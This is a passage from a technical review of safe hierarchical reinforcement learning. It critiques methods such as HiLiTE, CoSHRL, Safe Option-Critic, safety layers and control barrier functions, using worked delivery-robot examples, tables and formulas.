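where $V_c(s_0)$ is the present policy's expected cost for an episode, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step and $T$ is the length of the episode. In their own grid world, the limit is 20, a step into a pit costs 10 and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. Even if the present policy costs nothing, the bound comes to 0.0025 per cent. Training in steps that small would take extremely long.

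Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation doesn't fully match their assumption of stable frequencies. They started from a random policy, which broke the constraint early in the grid world, and they used updates that only reduce cost whenever the policy was in violation. In one simulated task, where a point has to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, some training runs never recovered from unsafe states.

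Pankayaraj and Varakantham extend the theory to two levels. They show that the manager's decisions and the worker's steps both have stable long-run frequencies if every subtask ends after finitely many steps and the worker's starting states come from a fixed mixture. This lets them estimate the backward value from ordinary experience and use the earlier safety results. However, the earlier results cover one slowly changing policy in a fixed environment, and the manager's environment changes as its worker learns.

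### A worker that tries to arrive cheaply

HiLiTE's worker has no limit, but it does pay for cost. It receives a positive reward when it reaches the subgoal and zero otherwise, and it chooses actions to maximise

$$Q_{\text{worker}}(s,a) - \lambda\, Q^{c}_{\text{worker}}(s,a),$$

the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost of the rest of the subtask. Pankayaraj and Varakantham chose this reward because a worker that earns reward just for being close could settle for a dry spot near the subgoal.

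That incentive can return if $\lambda$ is too large. Suppose arriving is worth 10 and the lowest-cost route has a cost of 7. The trip is worth 3 when $\lambda = 1$, so the worker makes it, but −4 when $\lambda = 2$, so the worker does better by never arriving. The weight also stays the same however much of the budget is left. A robot with 9 wet steps to spare on its last leg might do well to take a short wet route, but its worker weighs cost as it would with none to spare. The manager can change the outcome only by setting a different subgoal.

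The experiments used grid worlds in which each step into a pit counted 10 toward a safety limit. In a four-room map, the agent earned 1,000 for reaching the goal, and a limit of 30 allowed three steps into pits. The direct route was full of pits, so the agent had to find a long way round. In a second map, the goal was worth 5,000 if the agent picked up a key first and 1,000 otherwise, with limits of 60 and 90. Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with an unconstrained hierarchy, the single-policy method of Satija and colleagues, and a method that derives local cost constraints from a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory for proving that a system stays stable.

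In the four rooms, only HiLiTE met the limit, and it earned as much reward as the unconstrained hierarchy. On the key map, HiLiTE met the limits with either three or seven subgoals and earned almost as much as the unconstrained hierarchy. Both single-policy methods also met the limits there but earned far less. A third task had puddles in a continuous space and a limit of 20 in the text but 30 in the plots. HiLiTE again did best. The Lyapunov method at first reached the goal but exceeded the limit, then stopped reaching the goal as it learned to meet the limit.

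These results are good evidence that subgoals help a constrained agent explore, but weaker evidence about where to place the constraint. No baseline was a hierarchy that gives its workers limits, so the experiments did not test the argument about splitting budgets. HiLiTE's worker also avoided pits on its own, and the comparison cannot separate its contribution from the manager's. Separating them would take an ablation like the one Gorbov and colleagues ran on their own method.

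### Searching with whole distributions

Lu and colleagues train CoSHRL's worker on random pairs of nearby states with a reward of −1 per step, so it learns short routes regardless of their cost. Alongside the policy, they train a network to predict the cost of each trip. It outputs a probability for each of a fixed list of possible costs rather than a single average, because a limit on the CVaR depends on the worst outcomes.

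The search grows a tree of waypoints from the starting point, using a variant of RRT*, a standard path-planning algorithm. Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm samples a new point close to the tree.
2. It connects the point to whichever nearby waypoint gives the shortest route from the start, among the connections that pass the cost check.
3. It reconnects older waypoints through the new point where this shortens their routes and the new connection passes the check.
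4. If the new point is near the goal, it saves the complete path.

For the cost check, the algorithm follows the path back to the start and combines the cost distributions of its segments. Suppose a path has two segments, and each costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities gives a total of 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01. The operation is called convolution. The worst tenth of outcomes then consists of the 1 per cent that cost 20 and another 9 per cent that cost 10, with an average of

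$$\frac{0.01 \times 20 + 0.09 \times 10}{0.1} = 11.$$

The algorithm rejects the second segment under a limit of 10 and accepts it under a limit of 12. Since costs are never negative, extending a path that is over the limit cannot bring it back under, so the algorithm can reject it early without ruling out any path that would meet the limit.

Lu and colleagues prove that, if the search radius is large enough, the search finds the best permitted path with probability one as the number of samples grows. This requires the best path to have neighbours of similar length and cost, because random sampling would otherwise never come close to it. They also prove that any path the search returns is within the limit, however early it stops. The theorem defines a path's cost as the sum of the network's predicted distributions, so its guarantees apply to the predicted cost and not to the cost the robot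 incurs when it drives the path.

The algorithm's tree keeps only the shortest route to each waypoint that has passed the check, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about the best path. Suppose the robot can reach a doorway by a wet route of 5 metres with a risk of 8 or a dry route of 8 metres with no risk, and the corridor beyond adds a risk of at least 5. With a risk limit of 10, only the dry route leads on to the goal, but the tree will replace it with the shorter wet one. Parimi and Williams avoid this by dropping a route only when another is at least as good in both length and risk. Lu and colleagues' search may still complete the dry path before it discovers the wet route, but more sampling does not seem to guarantee this.

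### How often the robot went over

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with two hazards, where each step inside a hazard counted as 1 toward the safety limit. With limits of 4, 7 and 10, the robot exceeded the limit in 4, 6 and 6 per cent of runs. It reached the goal nearly every time. They used the same frozen worker for all three limits. Two constrained methods without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal. In a second task, the agent received only camera-like images of a clover-shaped labyrinth with a hazard in the middle. With limits of 0, 4 and 8, it exceeded the limit in 2, 4 and 5 per cent of runs.

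The costs in these tests were not random, so prediction errors are the most likely cause of the overruns. Lu and colleagues suggest that these errors grow as a path spends longer in a hazard. A limit of 0 bans the agent from entering the hazard, but it still did so once in every fifty runs.

In a harder maze test, Lu and colleagues set the cost of each hazardous step to 0, 1 or 2 at random and applied the limit of 10 to the average cost of the worst 90, 50 or 10 per cent of runs. (They write these fractions as $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.5 and 0.1, so their $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$ in the CVaR formula given earlier.) For comparison, they ran the planner from *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019), which also searches for waypoints but ignores cost.

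| Planner | Mean cost | Average over the fraction it limits | Average over the worst 10% | Runs above 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, worst 90% | 7.90 | 8.47 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.83 |
| CoSHRL, worst 50% | 6.68 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.58 |
| CoSHRL, worst 10% | 6.47 | 12.11 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.60 |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | 8.06 | No limit | 15.14 | 30.5% | 52.98 |

CoSHRL met the limit at the two looser settings but exceeded it at the strictest, averaging 12.11 against a limit of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's fixed list of possible costs, which rounds the distribution and cuts off its long tail. Chance may also have contributed, because only ten of their 100 trials fall in the worst tenth. Stricter settings still made the robot safer, and the strictest added less than one step to the average path.

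### When segments go wrong together

Convolution is correct only if the segments' costs are independent. They were nearly independent in the maze because the simulator drew a new random cost at every step. In an office, they may be correlated, for example because the same cleaner mopped both corridors or the robot has a worn tyre all day. If the two segments that each cost 10 with probability 0.1 always go wrong together, the total is 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the worst tenth averages 20. The search would still calculate 11 and accept the path under a limit of 12.

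| Segments | Mean total cost | Worst-tenth average if independent | Worst-tenth average if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 50 |

The mean total cost is the same whether or not the segments are independent, because expected costs add up either way. This error therefore affects a limit on the CVaR but not a budget on the expected total, like HiLiTE's. The error grows with the number of segments, so it is worst on long tasks, which are the ones designers want a hierarchy for.

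Research on road traffic has the same problem with travel times. *Efficient Stochastic Routing in Path-Centric Uncertain Road Networks* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 trips over two stretches of road. Eighty drivers took 10 minutes on each stretch, and the other twenty took 15. Convolution would give a 4 per cent chance that the whole trip takes 30 minutes, but 20 per cent of the trips did. The paper uses a model that stores the joint distribution of travel times for short paths with enough recorded trips, and assembles longer paths from overlapping pieces. This captures the dependence between neighbouring stretches but slows the search, because it invalidates a standard shortcut for discarding inferior routes early.

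If the dependence has a known common cause, the manager can treat each state of that cause separately. *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026) models the segments of a route as independent given the state of a shared environment, then averages over the possible states. A delivery robot could combine the segments once for days when the cleaner has mopped and once for days when nobody has, then weight the two results by how often each kind of day occurs. In the example, with mopping on one day in ten, this gives the correct answer of 20. But the worker's network would have to predict costs for each kind of day separately, whereas a network trained on all days together learns only the mixture.

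A more cautious fix doesn't require knowing the cause. The CVaR of a total is never greater than the sum of the segments' CVaRs, so the manager can add those instead of convolving the distributions. For two segments this gives $10 + 10 = 20$, which is a safe upper bound however they depend on each other. However, the manager will reject many acceptable routes. With five independent segments, it would calculate 50 when the correct figure is 19.

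Dependence between segments can also be useful, because the first segment then gives information about the second. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2025) plans routes for a Mars rover that does not know how difficult some stretches of terrain will be. When the rover observes one stretch, it updates its estimates for similar ones, and the best plan sometimes includes a detour solely to make such an observation. CoSHRL chooses its whole path before the robot sets off, so a robot that finds the first corridor wet will still drive into the second.

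Replanning at each waypoint would help, but repeating the same CVaR check would not be enough. Lamarre and Kelly explain that a plan that minimises the CVaR from the start may no longer minimise it when the robot evaluates the remaining journey partway through. After several dry legs, for example, a delivery may have no chance of ending up among the worst tenth, so the original plan can allow more risk from there on. A fresh calculation would leave out the low cost of those dry legs and use the worst tenth of outcomes for the remaining legs alone. One remedy in the literature they review is to add the cost already incurred to the state.

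### What the manager has to get right

A constraint on the manager can still hold when the task is divided into subtasks if the cost the manager assigns to each subtask equals the cost the worker will incur. At a minimum, this requires recording costs throughout each subtask, not only at its end.

The predictions also have to be accurate for the routes that the manager chooses, which is harder than being accurate on average. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this problem for distances. If the network wrongly predicts that two distant places are close together, the search will plan a path through this "wormhole". The same can happen with costs. Suppose ten crossings of the wet patch each cost 6, and the network's predictions are too high or too low by 2 at random. At least one crossing will almost certainly appear to cost 4, and a search with a limit of 5 will pick it, even if the errors cancel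 out over all ten.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that training several networks on the same data and combining their predictions was crucial for planning from images. It made little difference whether they used the average or the largest predicted distance. For costs, the largest prediction seems the better choice, because it is less likely to be an underestimate.

The planner's cost predictions have to be about the worker that will follow its waypoints. In the method of Feng and colleagues, the planner predicts costs using a worker that ignores safety, but a second worker, fine-tuned to avoid cost, follows the waypoints. The fine-tuning should make the planner's predictions too high rather than too low, but this isn't guaranteed because the second worker may take routes that the first never tried. On the hardest single-robot problems in a two-dimensional task, the average cost was 3.98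 for the first worker alone, 4.19 for the second worker alone, and 3.09 for the planner with the second worker. These averages vary widely between runs, but they suggest that choosing better waypoints improved safety more than retraining the worker did.

Even with the right worker, CoSHRL's predicted cost for a segment can be wrong because it assumes the robot begins exactly at the waypoint. A real robot may arrive half a metre to one side, or too fast for the next turn. This hardly matters in a maze where the state is only a position, but it could matter a lot for a heavy robot on wet tile.

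Finally, the worker must not change after the manager has learned the worker's costs, because the estimates would go out of date. CoSHRL meets this condition as long as its worker stays frozen, but Lu and colleagues suggest that a future version could request more training when the worker wrongly treats a place as unreachable. The cost network would then need retraining too, and the manager would have to recheck its existing plans. HiLiTE does not meet the condition during training because both of its policies keep learning.

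Even if all these conditions were met, the manager would not control individual steps. Closer waypoints give it more control but bring back the long sequence of decisions that the hierarchy was supposed to shorten. To prevent isolated unsafe actions, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a cost limit for each action and checks every action against it just before the agent acts. A manager that decides once every ten steps cannot do this.

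## Safe option-critic and the penalty on unpredictable outcomes

Another approach is to train the workers themselves to behave safely. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) tried this with options in *Safe Option-Critic*, treating behaviour as unsafe if its outcome is hard to predict. Their method penalises the agent when the reward differs from the agent's prediction, and it uses no budget or separate cost function.

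### Learning the options and the manager together

The method builds on option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) to learn options without subgoals or extra rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns an internal policy and an ending rule for each option, and a policy over options, which is the manager. A critic estimates $Q(s,o)$, the expected return from running option $o$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,o,a)$, the same return if the first action is $a$. Each internal policy shifts towards actions with a higher $Q(s,o,a)$, which includes the rewards from later options. An option becomes more likely to end where $Q(s,o)$ is lower than $V(s)$, the value of letting the manager choose again, and less likely where it is higher. In a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, Bacon and colleagues found that the learned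 options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked those as subgoals.

### How the penalty works

The penalty uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the critic predicted before a step and what it predicts after it. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 40, the robot takes a step and receives 3, and the critic now predicts 45. Without a discount, the error is $3 + 45 - 40 = 8$. In the algorithm, the error is

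$$\delta = r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o,a), \qquad U(s',o) = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$. So $U$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running. (The algorithm uses the value of the best next option for $V$ here.)

When the critic is accurate, the errors average zero, so their mean square is their variance. Jain and colleagues define the "controllability" of a state and option as the negative of this mean square,

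$$C(s,o) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_o}\big[\delta^2\big],$$

and train the agent to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,o_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,o_0)\,\big],$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the initial state and option, and $\psi$ is a fixed weight. Setting $\psi = 0$ gives ordinary option-critic. At each step, the algorithm does the following.

1. It lets the current option pick an action, observes the reward and next state, and computes $\delta$.
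2. If the agent is in its initial state and running its initial option, it stores the action and $\delta^2$.
3. It uses $\delta$ to correct the critic.
4. It changes the internal policies, making the latest action more likely in proportion to $Q(s,o,a)$ and the stored action less likely in proportion to $\psi\delta^2$.
5. It updates the ending rule exactly as option-critic does. If the option ends, the manager picks another.

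The penalty therefore applies only to actions from the initial state and option. Jain and colleagues suggest extending it to the whole trajectory in future work. The restriction matters little in a grid where every episode starts in a random cell, because an agent that starts beside a noisy cell can learn not to step onto it. But in a game that always starts the same way, the penalty applies only to the first move. Any effect on later play has to come through weights that the neural network shares between states.

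The algorithm also applies the stored penalty at every step, while the formula includes it once per episode, so the same $\psi$ has more effect in longer episodes.

### A penalty that vanishes on paper

The 2018 derivation defines the error differently from the algorithm. It uses the expected reward and an average over possible next states:

$$\delta = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s',o) - Q(s,o,a).$$

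But the paper defines $Q(s,o,a)$ as the sum of the first two terms of this error. With an exact critic, the error is therefore zero in every state, however random the environment is, and the objective reduces to that of ordinary option-critic. The algorithm still has a penalty because it computes the error from the reward and next state that the agent observed.

The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), partly fixes this by using the observed reward in the formula, but it still averages over next states. With an exact critic, the formula therefore measures only noise in the immediate reward. The table compares the three versions for a step that gives a reward of −15 or 15 with equal probability, and for a skid that gives no reward but leaves the robot in a state with a value of either 10 or 30.

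| Mean squared error with an exact critic, no discount | 2018 formula | 2021 formula | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of −15 or 15 | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Skid to a place worth 10 or 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The algorithm's error is the most useful of the three for a delivery robot, but the derivation doesn't fully cover it. Both versions of the paper simplify the update by showing that $\delta$ does not change when the internal policies change, which is true of the written formulas but not of the observed error. A worker that learns to recover from a skid could raise the value of the worse landing place from 10 to 25, making the possible outcomes closer in value, but the update gives the worker no credit for this.

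While the critic is still learning, $\delta^2$ also includes the critic's errors. A perfectly predictable corridor looks risky if the critic's estimate is off by 10, since this adds 100 to the squared error. The penalty can therefore discourage exploration as well as risk.

### Only the internal policies change

In both versions of the derivation, the penalty drops out of the gradient for the ending rule. The policy over options has no safety term either, because it chooses by $Q$, which contains only reward. Suppose two options reach the lift with the same average reward, but one crosses a patch where the reward is unpredictable. The manager doesn't favor the predictable one, and the ending rule isn't trained to stop the robot at the edge of the patch.

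The rule for ending an option can depend on more than reward. For example, *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) adds a learned penalty for switching that depends on the state and the current option, though this penalty is unrelated to safety.

Jain and colleagues assume that each option handles its own safety, and interpret the result as risk-averse behaviour overall. The introduction to the journal version goes further and suggests that a hierarchy is automatically safe if every part meets the safety conditions. Neither paper proves this, and options that are safe individually can still combine into an unsafe trajectory.

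The learned policies also match the idea only loosely. Jain and colleagues plotted the four options separately in 2021, and each behaved safely in only part of the grid. The combined policy was more sensible than the individual options, so safety depended partly on which option the manager picked in each place, even though the manager had no safety term.

### What the experiments found

The 2018 grid experiment used four rooms with a patch of "frozen" cells in one hallway. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50, ordinary cells gave none, and each step onto a frozen cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15. The frozen reward averaged zero, so an agent maximizing only expected reward had no reason to avoid the patch. Its variance is 75, so at $\psi = 0.05$ a first step onto the patch carries a penalty of 3.75. With the discount of 0.99, an agent near the goal would lose roughly the same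 amount by arriving eight steps later.

Jain and colleagues trained four options for 600 episodes and averaged the results over 200 trials. With the penalty, returns varied less and the agent visited the frozen cells less often, usually taking the other hallway. The agents with and without the penalty also used different, separately tuned learning rates for the critic and ending rule, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

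In a second task, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. At $\psi = 0.25$ it learned faster and its returns varied less over 50 trials. This result is harder to interpret. The task gives a reward of exactly 1 for each step the pole stays up, and its simulated physics are deterministic, so an exact critic would have had no error to penalise. The penalty may have helped by steering the agent away from states that the critic predicted badly.

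The journal version replaced the pole with a continuous world that has a puddle in the middle. Rewards in the puddle were again noisy and averaged zero, and the penalised agent entered it less often. Rewards in the grid's frozen cells also became noisier, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. With the new weight of 0.1, the penalty for a first step onto the frozen patch is 22.5, six times the old one.

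The Atari experiments used a version of option-critic with a small penalty for switching options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that such a penalty is useful because options trained only for return tend to disappear over time. Primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally. Jain and colleagues trained on 80 million frames and then tested each agent on 100 games. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

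| Weight $\psi$ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

At its best weight, the penalised agent beat the ordinary one in every game. But the best weight differed between games, and choosing it from the same scores the paper reports favours the penalised agent. In Q*bert the gain was 761 points, about equal to the standard error for two sets of 100 games. At a weight of 0.15, the penalised agent scored 1,478, compared with 16,881 for the ordinary one. The most consistent Q*bert agent, at 0.25, was also the worst, because it failed in nearly every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a weight of 0.05 made the scores more variable.

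The journal version repeats the same Atari figures, with a caption describing them as averages over five independent training runs. The 2018 paper mentions only the 100 test games.

These experiments show that the penalty can reduce visits to places with noisy rewards. They don't test whether such places are dangerous, because places in the grid and the puddle world counted as unsafe if their rewards were noisy.

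### Certain harm and harmless luck

A hazard that always does the same damage has no variance. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors. One is wet and always causes wheel damage worth 5. In the other, an office worker tosses a coin and tips the robot 20 on heads and nothing on tails. The outcome varies only in the second corridor, where the robot loses nothing.

| Corridor | Average reward | Variance | Value with $\psi = 0.2$ |
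|---|---|---|---|
| Certain damage | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Harmless lottery | 10 | 100 | −10 |

The robot chooses the damage even though damage counts against the reward here. If the designer instead records damage as a separate cost, as in a CMDP, the wet corridor has a value of 0 and the penalty does not reflect the harm at all.

Variance also fails to distinguish a rare disaster from ordinary luck. A 1 per cent chance of a crash that loses 100 has a variance of 99. A coin toss that wins or loses 10 has a variance of 100, so it receives a slightly larger penalty. The CVaR, here the average over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, is −100 for the crash and −10 for the coin toss, so a limit on it would distinguish them.

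### From one step to the whole return

Later work by some of the same researchers extended the penalty beyond the first step. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, trained a single policy without options and penalised the variance of the whole return. They calculate it by working backwards, as for reward:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\sigma(s',a')\,\big].$$

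The variance of the return is a discounted sum of squared errors along the path. Safe Option-Critic uses only the first term of that sum, so a noisy patch ten steps away does not contribute to its penalty.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, Jain, Patil and colleagues reduced the variance by 93, 39 and 24 per cent compared with a standard method, while the average return fell by 12, 16 and 14 per cent. This trade-off between caution and return is more believable than the Atari results, where the best settings seemed to improve both score and consistency.

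Safe option-critic's policy update misses part of the objective. Suppose a lift takes the robot at random to one of two floors. A delivery on the first floor is worth 10, and on the second floor the robot can choose a route worth 10 or one worth 16. The reward for each route is certain, so the update applies no variance penalty on the second floor and favours the route worth 16. But before the robot takes the lift, the policy of always choosing that route has an average reward of 13 and a variance of 9. With a penalty weight of 1, its penalised value is 4, compared with 10 if the robot always takes the worse route. Most owners would still prefer the update's choice, since the exact objective would require the robot to give up reward on the second floor merely to match the first.

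*Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*, by Jain and Precup, adds a safety term based on the variance of the whole return to all three parts of option-critic. The internal policies favour actions with high reward and low variance. An option becomes more likely to end when its variance is above the average for the available options, and the manager chooses options by $Q - \psi\sigma$. In principle this repairs the main omission of Safe Option-Critic, because the manager can now choose the less variable of two equally rewarding options.

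When an option ends, the published algorithm is optimistic about the manager's next choice. It updates the reward critic as if the manager will pick the option with the highest value, and the variance critic as if the manager will pick the one with the lowest variance. Suppose one option has a value of 10 and a variance of 100, and another has a value of 6 and a variance of 0. The critics then predict a value of 10 and a variance of 0, a combination that neither option has. As with an ordinary cost critic, the estimate should use the option that the manager will choose.

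Jain and Precup found that the penalty made returns vary much less over 50 trials in a four-rooms environment with a noisy patch. On two simulated robot tasks, it made ten training runs more alike. They did not compare a safety term in all three parts with one in the internal policies alone, so the experiments do not show how much the manager's term contributed.

A second critic for variance adds another source of error. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes it and instead measures the spread of the value estimates during training, again with a single policy. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, this reduced the standard deviation of episode returns by 63 per cent. But uncertainty in an estimate of the average return is different from variance in the return itself. The convergence proof requires only that the variance estimates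 stay bounded, so it does not show that the penalty matches the true variance.

### Other ways to make options sensitive to risk

Two years before Safe Option-Critic, *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2016) gave the manager a different objective, which was to maximise the probability that the total reward reaches a threshold. The paper added the reward collected so far to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues later added the remaining budget. The manager picks a skill and then draws a number that controls how boldly the skill runs, such as how hard a simulated footballer kicks the ball when dribbling.

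When its team was losing 1–0 with 150 steps left, the footballer dribbled hard, scored about 74 goals in 100 episodes and lost the ball to the goalkeeper 21 times. When its team was winning 1–0, it wasted time, scored about one goal and lost the ball seven times. An agent trained on expected reward scored fewer than two goals from the losing position, because it settled for the small rewards for dribbling and moving towards the ball.

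The same skill can therefore be bold or cautious depending on what has happened so far, which a fixed penalty on variance does not allow. For safety, a designer could replace reward with cost and maximise the probability of staying within a budget. But a robot that has already exceeded its budget would then have no further reason to be careful. A follow-up, *Situationally Aware Options* (2017), lists risk among several things that could control a skill, but concentrates on how forcefully the agent acts.

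*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) trains options with CVaR, which gives weight to bad outcomes without penalising unusually good ones. Another remedy is to measure the variance of a safety cost instead of the reward. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a method for single policies that takes the highest single-step cost and limits the sum of its mean and a multiple of its variance. A hazard that always does the same damage still raises the mean, and a random tip has no effect because it is not a cost.

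## Cost limits and action filters for workers

A penalty on unpredictable outcomes does not penalize a worker for harm that is certain to occur. Recording the harm as a cost solves this problem. A designer can then either limit that cost in the worker's training objective or filter the worker's actions.

### A limit in the training objective

A cost limit gives the worker a small constrained problem of its own. If $G$ is the mixture of subgoals that the manager issues during training, the worker's problem is

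$$\max_{\pi_{\text{worker}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\Big[\sum_t r_{\text{worker}}\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d_{\text{worker}},$$

where both sums run over a single leg and $d_{\text{worker}}$ is the limit per leg. A Lagrange multiplier can enforce this limit as it does for a single policy.

*Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) separates planning from control and optimises the constraint at the control level. The paper compares this design in simulation with a flat policy, a single policy with no manager above it. In some scenarios the flat policy performed worse when prioritising safety, while the hierarchy met the constraints without losing performance.

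One likely reason is that the worker only has to reach a waypoint three metres away without touching wet tile, whereas a flat policy has to learn the whole route and the hazards together. A flat policy can also meet its cost limit by standing still. In the C-shaped maze used by Gorbov and colleagues, where the limit was 25, three flat methods had average costs of 6.8, 13 and 19.4 but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stayed where it was. Their own hierarchy, which has safety terms at both levels, reached the goal in 88 per cent of runs at an average cost of 15.2. Neither comparison shows that the worker is the best place for the constraint, because neither includes a hierarchy with the constraint only at the manager.

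The worker's limit applies to an average over subgoals. Suppose $d_{\text{worker}}$ is 0.2 wet steps per leg. If 95 per cent of the waypoints in training lead to dry legs and the other 5 per cent to legs with 4 wet steps, the average is 0.2 and the worker has met its limit. Training then does nothing more to reduce the wet steps on those legs, and the average will exceed the limit if the manager later chooses those waypoints more often.

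The worker also has to learn what is unsafe. Gorbov and colleagues teach it with two networks, one that predicts the next state and one that estimates the probability that a state is safe. During training, they run the worker's policy inside the first network for a random number of steps, always fewer than the manager's interval, and reward the worker if the second network rates the resulting state as safe. They also tried adding up the predicted cost of every step, but this made training less stable and the worker less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and the errors that accumulate over long predictions.

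These networks first learned from 30,000 random steps collected before training began. In the maze, the safety network could then recognise only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. A worker that learns about hazards such as wet tile from experience has to encounter some of them before it can learn to avoid them.

### Replacing a risky action

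*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that filters the worker's actions through a "safety layer", which modifies them. Gorbov and colleagues call this method Safe HIRO. In simulation, it kept the robot in a safe region and lost less performance than a constrained flat model did.

The benchmark paper *GUARD* (2023) gives the general form of a safety layer. The policy proposes an action $a^{\text{ref}}$, and the layer finds the closest action whose predicted cost is within the limit:

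$$a^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a - a^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s)^\top a + \bar c \le d.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the part of the predicted cost that does not depend on the new action, and $g(s)$ is a learned slope that gives the change in cost for each unit of change in the action. With one constraint, the solution is a single formula:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = a^{\text{ref}} - \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{g^\top a^{\text{ref}} + \bar c - d}{g^\top g}\Big\}\, g.$$

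For example, suppose the cost is a score that rises smoothly as the robot approaches the wet patch. The score is now 0.5, the limit is 0.8, and each metre per second of speed towards the patch adds 0.5 to the predicted score. If the worker proposes 0.9 metres per second, the predicted score is 0.95, which is 0.15 over the limit. Dividing 0.15 by the slope of 0.5 gives a speed reduction of 0.3 metres per second, so the robot drives at 0.6 metres per second.

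This correction depends on the slope of the cost. If the cost is 0 on dry tile and 1 on wet tile, a small change in speed almost never changes it, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and the formula gives no usable correction. Safe HIRO therefore needs a differentiable cost, meaning one with a well-defined slope, and in practice the slope must also be informative near the hazard. Gorbov and colleagues add that the cost function must be known in advance. The general form in *GUARD* relaxes this second requirement because it learns the slope from data.

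Gorbov and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated task in which a car has to drive fast between two walls. They could not train Safe HIRO with the original yes-or-no cost. With a cost that included the distance to the walls, Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216, while their own method earned 750.1. Safe HIRO had the better safety score (−480 versus −228.7, where lower is safer). The score depends on speed as well as distance, so a slow car would tend to do well on safety and badly on reward.

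Another filter described in *GUARD*, the Unrolling Safety Layer, uses the slope of a cost critic instead:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = a^{\text{ref}} - \frac{\eta}{Z}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a^{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_c(s,a^{\text{ref}}) - d\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $Z$ a scaling factor. The expected future cost $Q_c$ can change smoothly even if the cost of each step is 0 or 1, because driving slightly faster may slightly raise the chance of skidding into the water later. It also covers more than the next step. However, the correction is only as reliable as the critic.

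Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a hierarchical design in which the manager learns to choose subgoals that bring high reward and few corrections from the safety layer. They object that the layer checks only one step ahead, so it cannot handle constraints over longer periods effectively. A fast robot may be on dry tile both now and after the next step, but already be too close to the patch to stop in time.

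### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes it possible to check one step at a time without running into this problem. It is a function $b(s)$ that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and it may fall only at a bounded rate. At every safe state there must be an action $a$ that satisfies

$$\dot b(s,a) \ge -\alpha\big(b(s)\big),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as the system approaches the boundary and is zero at the boundary itself. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition therefore never leaves, which makes the set an invariant safe set.

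Take a robot that drives straight towards the wet patch, and suppose its worker sets the speed $v$ directly. Let $x$ be the distance to the edge of the patch in metres, and let $b = x$. The distance falls at rate $v$, so $\dot b = -v$. With $\alpha(b) = b$, where time is in seconds, the condition becomes

$$-v \ge -x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le x.$$

At a distance of 0.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the worker proposes 0.8, the filter lowers it to 0.5, the nearest permitted speed. The filter does not change a proposed speed of 0.3.

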